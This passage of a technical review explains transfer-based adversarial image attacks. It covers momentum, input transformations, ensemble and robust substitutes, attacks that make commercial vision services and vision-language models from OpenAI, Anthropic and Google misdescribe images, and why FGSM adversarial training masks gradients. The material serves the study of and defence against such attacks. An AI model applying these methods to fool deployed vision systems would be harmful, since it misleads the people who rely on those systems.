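Dong and colleagues kept the many small steps but made each one depend on all the gradients so far. Their method, MI-FGSM, keeps a running total g, which starts at zero:

g_{t+1} = μ · g_t + ∇J(x_t, y) / ‖∇J(x_t, y)‖₁

x_{t+1} = clip(x_t + α · sign(g_{t+1}))

Dividing each gradient by its L1 norm prevents one very large gradient from dominating the total. The constant μ controls how quickly old gradients fade. At μ = 0 the method is ordinary iterative FGSM, and at μ = 1, which worked best, it adds all the gradients with equal weight.

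Suppose one pixel's rescaled slopes over five steps are 3, −1, 2, −1 and 2. Iterative FGSM would move the pixel up, down, up, down and up, for a net change of one step up. Momentum follows the sign of the running total, which is 3, 2, 4, 3 and then 5, so it moves the pixel up all five times. The brief reversals, which may be quirks of the substitute, no longer change the pixel's direction.

Momentum raised the success rate on VGG-16 from 36.5% to 57.9% in the 2026 benchmark, and it beat FGSM on every network. In Dong and colleagues' experiments, plain iterative FGSM's transfer rate fell gradually as the number of steps rose from one to ten, while MI-FGSM's stayed high. They showed that successive perturbations pointed in more similar directions with momentum, but noted that steadier steps also produce a perturbation with a larger L2 norm. Their results don't separate the two effects.

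### Smoothing out the substitute's quirks

Dong and colleagues compared making an adversarial example to training a model. In this comparison, the substitute corresponds to the training data, and transfer corresponds to doing well on new data. Many later attacks use the standard remedies for overfitting. The table gives benchmark results for some of them, all with a ResNet-50 as the substitute.

| Attack | What it changes | VGG-16 | Inception v3 | ViT | Swin |
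|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | Adds momentum | 57.9% | 37.4% | 14.5% | 28.1% |
| EMI-FGSM | Averages gradients at nearby points | 84.7% | 64.3% | 25.2% | 53.1% |
| DIM | Resizes and pads the image at random | 71.0% | 57.1% | 27.5% | 45.3% |
| L2T | Learns which transformations to use | 95.1% | 90.7% | 63.2% | 86.4% |
| BPA | Alters the backward pass | 96.9% | 84.9% | 41.4% | 65.3% |
| RAP | Looks for flat regions | 87.8% | 63.0% | 23.8% | 53.7% |
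| MEF | Looks for flat regions, with sampling | 95.3% | 91.4% | 68.4% | 88.3% |

*Boosting Adversarial Transferability through Enhanced Momentum* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2021) introduced EMI-FGSM. At each step, this attack computes gradients at several points spaced along the direction of the previous step's average gradient, then adds their average to the momentum. A small bend in the loss may change the gradient at one of these points but not at the others, so averaging weakens its influence while preserving the broader slope, which another network is more likely to share.

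**Transformed images.** *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples across Deep Neural Networks* (2023) describes attacks of this kind with one formula:

max over δ of the average over T of loss(f(T(x + δ)), y)

Here f is the substitute and T is a random transformation. DIM, one of the simplest versions, resizes the image at random and pads it back to a fixed size before computing each gradient. The image still shows the same object, but its pixels line up differently with the network's filters, so a perturbation that relies on exact alignment stops working. Applying a transformation before the substitute in effect gives the attacker a slightly different network without any extra training. L2T, from *Learning to Transform Dynamically for Better Adversarial Transferability* (2024), learns during the attack which combinations of transformations to sample.

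An attacker controls the substitute, so they can change its backward pass, which computes gradients, without changing its predictions. A rectified linear unit with a negative input passes no gradient back, even if a tiny change to the image would switch it on. The gradient therefore leaves out every path through units that are off. BPA replaces the unit's slope, in the backward pass only, with that of a smooth function called SiLU, so that some gradient gets through. It treats max-pooling layers, which normally pass gradient only to the largest input, in a similar way. The resulting gradient depends less on which of the substitute's units are on for a particular image.

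**Flat regions.** Suppose the substitute's loss has a narrow peak of height 10 and a wide plateau of height 6. An ordinary attack aims for the peak. If the target has the same landscape shifted slightly to one side, the loss at the point under the peak may drop to 1, while the loss in the middle of the plateau stays at 6. To find a plateau, RAP adds the small perturbation that lowers the loss most, then chooses the image whose loss remains highest under that perturbation. MEF works on the same principle but estimates the worst case by sampling points around the image.

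Tao, Peng and Wang report in *Prompting Adversarial Transferability via Path Flatness Attack* that recent work has established a strong correlation between flat loss surfaces and transfer. The correlation doesn't prove that flatness is the cause, since methods like MEF also use gradients from many nearby points, which helps for other reasons. RAP and MEF both look for flat regions, but their success rates on ViT are 45 points apart, so how an attack searches matters too.

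### Several substitutes at once

An attack can also avoid overfitting to one network by targeting several at once. According to the 2026 benchmark, Liu and colleagues first proposed this, averaging the networks' predicted probabilities. Dong and colleagues instead averaged the logits, the scores that go into softmax, and found that this transferred better. When they attacked three networks with MI-FGSM and tested the examples on Inception v3, the attack succeeded 87.9% of the time with averaged logits, 83.3% with averaged probabilities and 81.9% with averaged losses.

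These experiments also provide some of the best evidence that iterative FGSM is weak because it overfits. The table compares the best single substitute for each target with three substitutes used together.

| Target | FGSM, best single | FGSM, three | Iterative, best single | Iterative, three | MI-FGSM, three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 35.0% | 45.7% | 37.8% | 72.1% | 87.9% |
| Inception v4 | 28.2% | 39.9% | 22.8% | 61.0% | 81.2% |
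| Inception-ResNet v2 | 27.5% | 38.8% | 24.7% | 54.4% | 76.5% |
| ResNet-152 | 27.2% | 35.9% | 22.8% | 43.5% | 69.6% |

With three substitutes, iterative FGSM beats FGSM on every target. FGSM gains 9 to 12 points from the extra networks, while iterative FGSM gains 21 to 38. The larger gain is consistent with the extra steps exploiting a single network's quirks when there is only one substitute, because a quirk found in only one of three networks does less to raise their combined loss.

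Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack*, worked out a theory of such attacks. They imagine a whole population of networks that might be the target. The attacker wants the highest average loss over the population but can only measure the average over the substitutes. They define an example's transferability error as the difference between its population loss and that of the best permitted example. If each network outputs a number f, the right label is y and the loss is (f − y)², then

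average loss = (average output − y)² + variance of the outputs

Yao and colleagues call the first term vulnerability and the second diversity. Both reduce the transferability error, so they recommend strong substitutes whose outputs differ from one another. They warn that an attacker can't maximise both at once. They also derive an upper limit on the error, which is tighter with more substitutes and smaller weights, and looser if the substitutes depend heavily on one another. Experiments with 54 models supported the theory.

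The diversity term is an imperfect guide, however, because a higher average loss doesn't always mean more fooled networks. Suppose the right label is +1 and a negative output counts as an error. If two networks both output −0.5, the example fools both and the average loss is 2.25. If they output −1.5 and +0.5, the average loss rises to 3.25, but the example fools only one.

In the 2026 benchmark, MI-FGSM on the ResNet-50 alone fooled the four transformers 22.8% of the time on average. Attacking all four convolutional networks together raised this to 54.4%. The published table also includes those four networks as targets, with success rates of 99% or more, but these are white-box results and inflate the method's overall average.

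Wang and colleagues' figures for the transformers give little support to their conclusion that weighting every substitute equally is suboptimal and that four newer methods improve on it. SMER averages 55.3%, about a point better than equal weighting. SVRE and AdaEA are marginally worse, and CWA is much worse at 39.7%. MBA, the method that clearly helped, averages 71.0%. Its success supports the simpler advice to use more networks, because it fine-tunes the substitutes and samples many variants of them.

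### Choosing a better substitute

An attacker can also improve transfer by using a different substitute with the same attack. In *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* (2021), Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon used public ResNet-50 networks with different amounts of adversarial training as substitutes. The amount is the L2 length of the perturbations used in training, and zero means ordinary training. The table gives the success rates of targeted attacks with a budget of 16/255, each aimed at a randomly chosen wrong class.

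| Substitute's training perturbation | VGG-16 | Inception v3 | DenseNet121 | ViT | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.0% | 43.6% | 77.9% | 3.9% | 0.4% |
| 0.1 | 78.8% | 73.1% | 84.0% | 33.4% | 11.2% |
| 1 | 62.4% | 55.0% | 67.0% | 36.0% | 26.7% |

CLIP learned to match images with captions and never trained on ImageNet's labels, which makes it a particularly difficult target for attacks crafted on a ResNet-50. A little adversarial training of the ResNet-50 raised the attacks' success rate against CLIP from almost nothing to 11.2%.

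Attacks from a more robust substitute don't always transfer better. Success on every convolutional target peaked with a substitute trained at about 0.1 and fell substantially at higher values, while the two transformers in the table were easier to fool with a substitute trained at 1. An attacker who doesn't know the target's architecture would have to compromise between the two.

Springer and colleagues explain the peak by the features that networks use. A network with ordinary training relies partly on fragile features that few other networks share. Slight adversarial training reduces this reliance, so an attack has to change features that are more widely shared. Too much adversarial training stops the network from using many fragile features that ordinary targets still use, so the attack doesn't change them. The researchers supported this explanation with further tests, in which they altered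 images to make a substitute's internal features resemble those of a chosen image. The effect carried over to other networks much better from slightly robust substitutes than from ordinary or highly robust ones.

*Defense That Attacks*, a December 2025 study, reached a similar conclusion with more architectures. It used four small networks as substitutes, each in an ordinary and an adversarially trained version, and tested the examples on eight larger networks. With a budget of 16/255, ordinary targets averaged 32.9% accuracy against examples from ordinary substitutes and 26.6% against those from adversarially trained ones, a modest advantage for the adversarially trained substitutes. The difference was far larger for adversarially trained targets, whose accuracy fell from 48.1% to 13.2%. All the robust networks had the same kind of adversarial training, so the study doesn't show whether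 weaker adversarial training would have produced better substitutes.

DRA, one of the strongest methods in the 2026 benchmark, fine-tunes the ResNet-50 substitute so that its gradients point towards images more typical of a class in the real data. The resulting examples fooled ViT 75.3% of the time, compared with 14.5% for MI-FGSM on the unmodified network.

### The best results, and what they cost

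*Boosting Adversarial Transferability through Augmentation in Hypothesis Space* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduced OPS, the attack with the highest success rates on undefended targets. In the benchmark, its examples from the ResNet-50 fooled the seven other networks 90.6% to 98.8% of the time. The lowest rate, for ViT, is more than seven times FGSM's 11.9%.

OPS combines several of the ideas above. At each step, it many times adds random noise to the current image, applies a random chain of one to four transformations, and computes the gradient. It then averages these gradients and takes a momentum step. Guo and colleagues give a rationale similar to the one for input transformations. They want to attack many networks similar to the substitute, and adding noise or transforming the input imitates those networks with little computation.

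The attack is expensive. With T steps, N_e noise samples and N_p transformations for each sample, it needs

T × (N_p × N_e + 1)

gradient computations per image. FGSM needs one and MI-FGSM with ten steps needs ten. The default OPS settings of five and five need 260. In their own tests, Guo and colleagues used a smaller substitute, ResNet-18, against ViT:

| Samples of each kind | Gradients per image | Success on ViT |
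|---|---|---|
| 5 | 260 | 58.7% |
| 10 | 1,010 | 71.2% |
| 30 | 9,010 | 76.3% |

Increasing the number of gradients from 1,010 to 9,010 added only five points. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that at short running times, the much older DIM and a variant of it gave better results in the same time. The benchmark gives each attack's settings only in its accompanying code, so the paper doesn't show how much computation the 90.6% on ViT required.

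Even 9,010 gradients may be practical for an attacker, who can compute them on their own machine without querying the target. The number of gradients matters more when researchers compare methods. An attack that averages hundreds of gradients should beat one that uses ten, so a higher score alone doesn't show that its central idea is better.

### Newer attacks that don't beat older ones

Wang and colleagues found that several recent attacks do no better than earlier methods. VMI-FGSM, from 2021, adjusts each gradient using the average gradient in the surrounding region. It fooled VGG-16 70.8% of the time and ViT 31.9%. AI-FGTM, from 2022, had success rates of 52.9% and 13.2% on the same two models, which is worse than plain MI-FGSM. AdaMSI-FGM, from 2024, had rates of 64.6% and 15.1%.

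An older method also beat a newer one among input transformations. DEM, a 2020 method that averages gradients over several resized copies of the image, reached 93.1% on VGG-16 and 48.2% on ViT, while MaskBlock, published in 2025, reached 64.3% and 17.0%. Wang and colleagues blame unfair comparisons, in which researchers left out strong earlier methods or compared an input transformation only with attacks that don't transform the input.

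This criticism is largely convincing, though some of the losing methods also need less computation. VMI-FGSM and DEM use several gradients at each step, whereas AI-FGTM and AdaMSI-FGM mainly change the momentum and step size. The benchmark's lead author also helped develop VMI-FGSM, but other teams' methods achieved the best results. Many newer attacks did beat the old ones by a wide margin.

### Choosing the wrong class is much harder

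Success rates fall sharply when the attacker wants one particular wrong answer, even if the attack runs for 300 steps instead of ten. The table compares five of the benchmark's methods in both settings, with the same perturbation budget and ResNet-50.

| Attack | VGG-16, untargeted | VGG-16, targeted | ViT, untargeted | ViT, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPS | 98.8% | 19.7% | 90.6% | 13.0% |
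| L2T | 95.1% | 80.5% | 63.2% | 41.5% |
| DeCoWA (warps the image) | 98.7% | 20.7% | 59.8% | 7.2% |
| BSR (shuffles and rotates blocks) | 96.8% | 27.2% | 54.3% | 4.4% |
| BFA (disrupts features in a hidden layer) | 94.1% | 4.2% | 52.7% | 1.0% |

A targeted attack transfers only if the altered features lead both networks to predict the same chosen class. OPS, which was nearly perfect in the untargeted test, produced the chosen class on unseen undefended networks only 13.0% to 34.3% of the time.

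L2T is a notable exception. It had the highest targeted success rate on every unseen undefended network in its group, although its designers didn't build it specifically for targeted attacks. In their discussion, Wang and colleagues instead name the Everywhere Attack, a specialised method that tries to add evidence for the chosen class in many parts of the image, but their table shows it reaching only 64.2% on VGG-16 and 23.0% on ViT, well below L2T on both.

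The loss function also affects transfer. In tests by Springer and colleagues, attacks using an ordinary substitute and the usual cross-entropy loss made VGG-16 predict the chosen class only 9.6% of the time. Maximising the chosen class's logit instead raised this to 40.0%. A logit can keep rising after the probability is already close to 1, so the attack can keep adding evidence for the class. Using the slightly robust substitute as well raised the rate to 78.8%. This is close to L2T's result on VGG-16 in the 2026 benchmark, although the two studies used different images and model versions.

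## Do transferred attacks work on deployed vision systems?

Transferred attacks make commercial vision systems misrecognise images, and they work on at least one model in use in December 2026. Published success rates range from a few per cent to nearly 100%, depending on the system, the substitute model and how the researchers define success.

### How deployed systems differ from benchmark classifiers

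Laboratory tests such as the benchmark by Wang and colleagues use images of one size with known labels, and any wrong answer counts as a success. The 2016 attacks on models hosted by MetaMind, Amazon and Google were similar, because the researchers had supplied the digit images used for training. A company's own image-recognition service is harder to attack, and the results are harder to score.

The attacker doesn't know what images the service was trained on or what labels it uses. Different training data may make the service's gradients less similar to the substitute's. Different labels can also make an attack that works on the substitute irrelevant to the service. For example, a perturbation that makes an ImageNet classifier mistake one dog breed for another doesn't cause an error if the service only returns the label "dog".

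A service may also resize or compress an image before passing it to its network. If it halves the image's width and height by averaging blocks of four pixels, FGSM's changes cancel in any block where it brightened two pixels and darkened two. JPEG compression similarly discards fine detail. Attackers can prepare for this by computing gradients on resized or cropped copies. *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) reports that JPEG compression and reducing the number of grey levels did little to stop transferred attacks on models that match images with text. However, those attacks also change the text, which compressing the image doesn't undo.

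Many services return a list of labels with confidence scores. *Transfer Attacks Revisited* (Mao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which Amazon's service labelled a picture of a baseball "Sports" (91.7%), "Sphere" (86.7%) and "Baseball" (78.9%). All three labels are reasonable, so checking only the top one is a poor test of whether the service is right. Researchers have to decide which labels to accept and how confident the service must be. If they accepted only "Baseball" and set the threshold at 80%, the service's answer would count as wrong even without an attack.

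Vision-language models answer questions about images in sentences and have no fixed list of labels, so researchers usually have another language model judge whether a caption is wrong or describes what the attacker wanted.

### Four cloud services in 2022

Mao and colleagues tested Google Cloud Vision, AWS Rekognition, Alibaba's Aliyun and Baidu Cloud on two tasks, naming the object in photographs from ten ImageNet classes and classifying faces as male or female. Google's service didn't offer the second task. For each task, they altered 200 photographs using 180 combinations of substitute model and attack, producing 36,000 images. Most of the substitutes were ResNets of three depths, and the nine attacks included FGSM and PGD.

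For the object task, they listed by hand which of each service's labels fitted each class. They ignored labels with a confidence below 50% from Google and Amazon, or below 10% from Alibaba and Baidu, which tend to give lower scores. An image counted as misclassified if none of the remaining labels fitted its true class, and as matched if any of them fitted the wrong class that the substitute chose, even if the right one was there too. The table gives the averages over all attacks made with ResNets.

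| Service | Misclassified | Matched |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 23.2% | 10.0% |
| Baidu | 19.3% | 2.9% |
| Amazon | 7.1% | 3.8% |
| Alibaba | 6.4% | 9.7% |

These rates include any mistakes the services would have made without the attack. Mao and colleagues warn against ranking the services by these rates, since the results depend on the ten classes and the hand-made lists.

As in the laboratory, FGSM transferred better than its iterative version, PGD. FGSM's misclassification rate was about seven percentage points higher than PGD's and about twelve points higher than that of DeepFool, which makes much smaller perturbations. Mao and colleagues suggest that the gradient at the original image probably transfers best.

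Their own data support the simpler explanation that FGSM makes larger changes. The L2 length of a perturbation correlated with misclassification at over 0.8. To test this further, they moved every pixel up or down by 0.1 at random, with up to 1,000 tries per image, until the result fooled the substitute. This method used no gradients, yet Google misclassified 39.1% of the resulting images, Baidu 36.7%, Alibaba 25.4% and Amazon 16.5%. All four rates are well above the averages in the table. On a 0-to-1 scale, 0.1 is about 25 grey levels, so some of the measured transfer may simply be the services' sensitivity to heavy noise.

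Other results departed from laboratory findings:

- **Depth.** Demontis and colleagues had found that simpler substitutes were more useful. On the cloud services, VGG-16 did about eight points better than both shallower and deeper VGG networks, while the depth of a ResNet made no difference on the object task. The two studies don't directly conflict, because Demontis and colleagues varied regularisation rather than the number of layers.
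- **Architecture.** An earlier laboratory study had found that examples made on VGG networks transferred best. No family of networks was consistently best against the services.
- **Pretraining.** Substitutes pretrained on all of ImageNet were more accurate, but their examples caused slightly fewer misclassifications on the object task. They produced slightly more matches.
- **Targeted attacks.** Earlier work had found that targeted examples almost never transfer, whereas all four services had some matches. This is weak evidence for targeted attacks, because the "target" was whatever wrong class the substitute predicted, and the attacker hadn't necessarily chosen it in advance.

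More recent work also suggests that benchmark results are a poor guide to commercial services. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) tested attacks on image search services run by Google, Baidu, Taobao and JD. Every attack it compared could fool a VGG-16 trained on ImageNet, but only the paper's own attack, which uses a public CLIP model as its substitute, worked on all the commercial systems.

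### Misrecognition in vision-language models

In a typical vision-language model, a vision encoder turns the image into lists of numbers, and a projector converts these into inputs for a language model, which generates the answer. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their encoders, so attackers use public ones, usually from CLIP.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, start with a photograph x and a target image that shows something else. They alter the photograph so that an encoder f gives similar outputs for both:

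max over δ of cos(f(x + δ), f(x_target)), with no pixel changing by more than epsilon

The attack takes 300 signed gradient steps and averages over three CLIP encoders. At each step, it uses a random crop covering at least half of the photograph. Without this cropping, most attacks failed.

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, found a weakness in this method. If the encoder is a vision transformer, a small shift of the image changes the contents of every patch, so two crops that share most of their pixels can still give almost unrelated gradients. Their newer attack averages the gradients from ten crops at each step to keep what they have in common. It also uses four CLIP encoders and extra images that resemble the target.

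Both studies count an attack as successful if a judge model scores the similarity between the captions of the altered photograph and the target image above 0.3. They also check for keywords that people chose for the target image, such as "kid", "eating" and "cake". The table gives results for 100 image pairs with an epsilon of 16/255. The first three rows are for the 2025 attack and the last three for the 2026 attack.

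| Target model | Similar caption | At least half the keywords | All keywords |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95% | 54% | 13% |
| Gemini 2.0 | 78% | 53% | 11% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 29% | 18% | 3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60% | 50% | 20% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 61% | 48% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 97% | 88% | 48% |

Newer models have replaced the first three. OpenAI also released GPT-6.2 versions of Astra and Sol in November 2026, so the results for those two apply to the earlier versions. Claude Sonnet 5.5 is still current.

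The headline success rates use a lenient criterion. GPT-4o's caption resembled the target's in 95% of cases but included every keyword in only 13%. But a targeted attack that fails can still stop a model from describing the picture properly. When earlier attacks failed against Gemini 2.0, 45% to 76% of its answers were vague, with words such as "blurry" or "abstract".

Smaller perturbations were much less effective against OpenAI's models. With a budget of 8/255, the 2026 attack succeeded 44% to 51% of the time on three GPT-6 models, but 98% of the time on xAI's Grok 4.7. At 4/255, no attack exceeded 20% on the GPT-6 models. Small differences between these rates mean little, because with 100 pairs a rate near 60% has a standard error of about five points. Zhao and colleagues report rates from 60% to 69% on GPT-6 Astra across experiments with the same attack settings.

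The 2025 attack succeeded on 40% of pairs against each of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, and on 85% against Claude Sonnet 5.5. OpenAI's newer models resist it better than GPT-4o did, but Anthropic's newer model is much easier to fool than Claude 3.5 Sonnet was. The two studies used different judge models, but that probably doesn't explain changes this large.

A better explanation may be that the substitutes match some companies' encoders more closely than others. In earlier tests by Zhao and colleagues, attacks built on a pair of CLIP encoders with 32-pixel patches fooled Claude 3.7 Sonnet 70% of the time, compared with 6% for a pair with 14-pixel patches. Against GPT-4o, the 14-pixel pair did better, succeeding 94% of the time compared with 79% for the 32-pixel pair.

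### Making a caption wrong in any way

In *Grounding-Driven Attack*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) set the easier goal of making the caption wrong in any way. They used three CLIP encoders and had a model judge the captions. The attack succeeded on 80.0% of images with GPT-4o, 66.8% with Gemini 2.0 Flash and 81.7% with GPT-5.4. All three models now have successors.

Zhang and colleagues' budget of 8/255 is an average over the image. The attack spreads a fifth of it evenly and concentrates the rest on regions that matter to the caption. If those regions fill a quarter of the image and have equal weight, each pixel there can change by 1.6 + 6.4 × 4 = 27.2 grey levels, so the results are not comparable with those of attacks that limit every pixel to 8/255.

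The attack concentrates on these regions because different models rely on different parts of an image. Zhang and colleagues compared the most important 20% of patches for a CLIP encoder with those for LLaVA, an open vision-language model. The overlap (shared area divided by combined area) was 0.112, about the same as the 0.111 expected from two random selections. A map of the regions that link the image to its caption overlapped more with LLaVA's, at 0.223. An attack on the objects named in the caption is therefore more likely to affect the parts of the image that another model uses.

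### Why some attacks don't transfer

Two studies from 2024, one by Schaeffer and colleagues and one by Rando and colleagues, found little or no transfer of adversarial images between open vision-language models. The images were meant to make the models produce output that their rules forbid, rather than misrecognise what was in a picture. Optimising an image on eight models at once did not make it transfer reliably.

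Gupta and colleagues proposed an explanation in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (October 2025), which contrasts attacks on the input with attacks on a network's internal representation. They expect an internal attack to transfer only if the two networks' representations are geometrically aligned, so that the same direction means the same thing in both. They treat an image given to a vision-language model as closer to an internal attack, because the projector converts the image before the language model receives it.

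They tested the idea in four settings. The first is the mathematical case of two networks that compute the same function with rotated representations. Suppose the first computes f(x) = w·φ(x), where φ(x) is its internal representation. If an attacker adds the most damaging perturbation of a given L2 length to φ(x), the share of the damage that carries over to the second network is

R = cos θ

where θ is the angle between w and its rotated version. For a random rotation in H dimensions, R averages zero and its typical size is about √(2/(πH)). With 512 dimensions, that is about 3.5% of the original effect, and half the time it pushes the output the wrong way.

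The second test used ten ResNet-18 classifiers that differed only in their random seeds. Gupta and colleagues made perturbations that pushed 20 CIFAR-10 images from one class towards another. Pixel perturbations worked about as well or slightly less well on the other networks. Hidden-layer perturbations rarely transferred, though those in the first layer sometimes did.

For language models, researchers optimised 80 vectors that are fed directly into the model before the text. These usually had no effect on independently developed models, but they did transfer among 13 versions of one Llama model that had received different amounts and kinds of further training. The internal representations of those versions had cosine similarities above 0.9, compared with below 0.05 for the independently developed models.

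The fourth test used 16 open vision-language models. Text optimised on two of them affected many of the others, with success rates from 0% to 100%. The models received no image, so this was effectively another test of language models. In a separate experiment, the researchers optimised the numbers that the projector passes to the language model, and these attacks did transfer. They concluded that differences between projectors prevent image attacks from transferring, while the language models behind them are similar enough to share weaknesses.

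The evidence for the general distinction is good, but classing images as internal attacks doesn't fit the results on commercial models. Zhao and colleagues used public encoders to change only the pixels of images, and this altered what GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5.5 reported seeing. In *X-Transfer Attacks*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) used CLIP encoders to make a single perturbation that fooled other CLIP encoders and vision-language models on many different images.

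The two sets of results may differ because an attack that causes misrecognition has to make the encoder register different objects, and each model's projector has learned to pass such information on. An attack optimised through one model's projector and language model can instead depend on details that other models don't share. Gupta and colleagues didn't test misrecognition in vision-language models, so this explanation is unproven. They also didn't test models that process images and text together from the start, without a separate projector.

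## Does training on FGSM examples stop transferred attacks?

Training a network on FGSM examples makes it harder to fool with adversarial examples made on other networks, but doesn't stop these attacks. The training can also make the network look safer than it is, because it sometimes makes the network's gradients useless to an attacker without removing the adversarial examples.

### The original method

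Goodfellow and colleagues trained a maxout network on MNIST digits with a loss that combines each clean image with its FGSM version:

α · J(θ, x, y) + (1 − α) · J(θ, x + epsilon · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y)), y)

"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" uses an α of 0.5, which gives the clean and perturbed versions of each example equal weight, and an epsilon of 0.25. It recomputes the perturbations throughout training so that they match the network's current weights.

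For a two-class linear classifier, FGSM finds the permitted perturbation that increases the loss most, so reducing the loss on FGSM examples always makes the classifier more robust. With a deep network, training can also reduce that loss by making FGSM a less effective attack.

The table shows the error rates before and after this training, with each network tested on examples from both.

| Examples made on | Undefended network | Adversarially trained network |
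|---|---|---|
| Undefended network | 89.4% | 19.6% |
| Adversarially trained network | 40.9% | 17.9% |

The improvement came from the direction of the perturbations. Networks trained with random noise of the same maximum size still misclassified 86% to 90% of FGSM examples. Adversarial training also slightly improved accuracy on clean digits, where the error rate was below 1%. But the adversarially trained network still misclassified a fifth of the transferred examples, and its average confidence when it misclassified an adversarial example was 81.4%.

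### Why a stronger transferred attack is a warning sign

Examples made on the undefended network fooled the trained network 19.6% of the time, slightly more often than the 17.9% for examples made from the trained network's own gradients. A good white-box attack should do at least as well as a transferred one, because an attacker with full access can do everything a black-box attacker can, including making the examples on another network. If a transferred attack does better, the white-box attack has missed some adversarial examples, and its success rate understates the danger.

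Papernot and colleagues called the underlying problem gradient masking. A defence leaves a model without useful gradients, but an attacker can use other means, such as a substitute, to find the directions to which the model is sensitive. They trained digit classifiers on FGSM examples with two values of epsilon, then attacked the classifiers with FGSM. The table gives the classifiers' error rates.

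| Epsilon in training | Epsilon in attack | Target's own gradients | Substitute's gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.3 | 10.12% | 38.54% |
| 0.15 | 0.4 | 43.29% | 71.25% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.91% | 1.31% |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 29.56% | 10.30% |

The classifier trained at 0.15 shows clear gradient masking, since examples made from the substitute fooled it much more often than examples made from its own gradients. Papernot and colleagues concluded that training against small perturbations only masks gradients, while training against larger ones prevents the black-box attack. The results for the classifier trained at 0.3 are encouraging, but they cover only FGSM, the attack used in training.

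Defensive distillation, an earlier defence, also masks gradients. The defender trains one network with its scores divided by a constant T, called the temperature, before the softmax. The defender then trains a second network to match the first one's probabilities at the same temperature, and sets T back to 1 after training. The scores entering the softmax are then T times larger than they were in training, so the second network gives nearly all the probability to one class and the loss gradient almost vanishes. A computer can round gradients this small to zero, and FGSM doesn't change a pixel whose gradient is zero.

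Papernot and colleagues tested distilled digit classifiers at temperatures of 5, 10 and 100. FGSM examples computed on the distilled network failed, but those computed on an undistilled substitute succeeded at every temperature. In *Blocking Transferability of Adversarial Examples in Black-Box Learning Systems*, Hosseini, Chen and colleagues (2017) also found that distillation gave no protection against black-box attackers.

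### How one-step training goes wrong

In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin and colleagues used the term "label leaking" to describe a network learning to infer the correct label from an FGSM perturbation. After training on FGSM examples, their Inception v3 model correctly classified 87.0% of FGSM examples with a budget of 16/255, but only 76.6% of clean ImageNet photographs.

Kurakin and colleagues avoided label leaking by training on the least-likely-class version of FGSM, which doesn't use the true label. Accuracy on one-step examples was 72.0% at the same budget, a little below the 77.3% on clean images. However, a similarly trained network classified only 1.5% of images correctly under a many-step version of the attack, hardly better than the 0.7% for ordinary training. They hoped black-box attackers would pose less of a threat, because many-step examples transfer poorly.

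Tramèr and colleagues showed in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* that even one-step examples transferred to this kind of network. They used least-likely-class attacks with a budget of 16/256 to test Kurakin and colleagues' Inception v3 and an Inception ResNet v2 trained the same way. The table gives the error rates.

| Attack | Inception v3, ordinary | Inception v3, one-step training | Inception ResNet v2, ordinary | Inception ResNet v2, one-step training |
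|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0% | 22.0% | 19.6% | 19.8% |
| One step, own gradient | 69.6% | 26.6% | 50.7% | 21.4% |
| One step, made on Inception v4 | 43.8% | 36.3% | 38.0% | 31.0% |
| Random start, then one step, own gradient | 80.0% | 64.8% | 56.3% | 37.5% |

Training on FGSM examples reduced Inception v3's error on transferred examples by only 7.5 points. On white-box examples, made with the trained model's own gradient, its error rate was less than five points above its rate on clean images, but adding a random start before the white-box step more than doubled the attack's success.

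Tramèr and colleagues explained that training on one-step examples can reach a low loss in two ways. The network can become robust, so that no permitted perturbation raises the loss much, or the loss can become so sharply curved around each training image that the gradient there is a poor guide to the worst perturbation. Their measurements fit the second outcome. A single step achieved 19% of the loss found by a many-step attack on the ordinary Inception v3, but only 7% on the network trained on one-step examples. The average gradient was larger after this training, so the loss had not just become flat.

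The trained network's examples were also weaker against other networks. Inception v4 misclassified 31.1% of them, compared with 39.2% of examples from the ordinary Inception v3. Tramèr and colleagues therefore argued that the network had not merely overfitted to the perturbations it saw in training, since the attack itself had become worse. *Single-step Adversarial training with Dropout Scheduling* (2020), however, attributes gradient masking to overfitting on one-step examples and proposes a remedy based on dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. Tramèr and colleagues had found that dropping input pixels sometimes helped on MNIST.

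During one-step training, a network's accuracy under PGD, the standard many-step attack, can also fall abruptly to zero. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) described this failure in *Fast Is Better than Free* and named it catastrophic overfitting. The table shows their results on CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255 and a PGD attack of 50 steps and ten random restarts.

| Training examples | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Training time |
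|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the original image | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12 minutes |
| Random start, FGSM step of 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12 minutes |
| Random start, FGSM step of 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12 minutes |
| Random start, FGSM step of 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12 minutes |
| Seven-step PGD | 82.46% | 50.69% | 69 minutes |

Plain FGSM changes almost every pixel by exactly epsilon, so the network never trains on smaller changes. Wong and colleagues started each pixel at a random point between −epsilon and +epsilon, took the gradient step, and clipped the total change to that range. This produces changes of varying sizes unless the step is large enough to push every pixel to the limit, as a step of 16/255 does. The random start used by Tramèr and colleagues doesn't solve the problem, because the random move and the gradient step are each half of epsilon, so every pixel's total change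 is 0, +epsilon or −epsilon. A digit classifier trained this way was over 90% accurate on the same kind of example but only 18.0% accurate under PGD.

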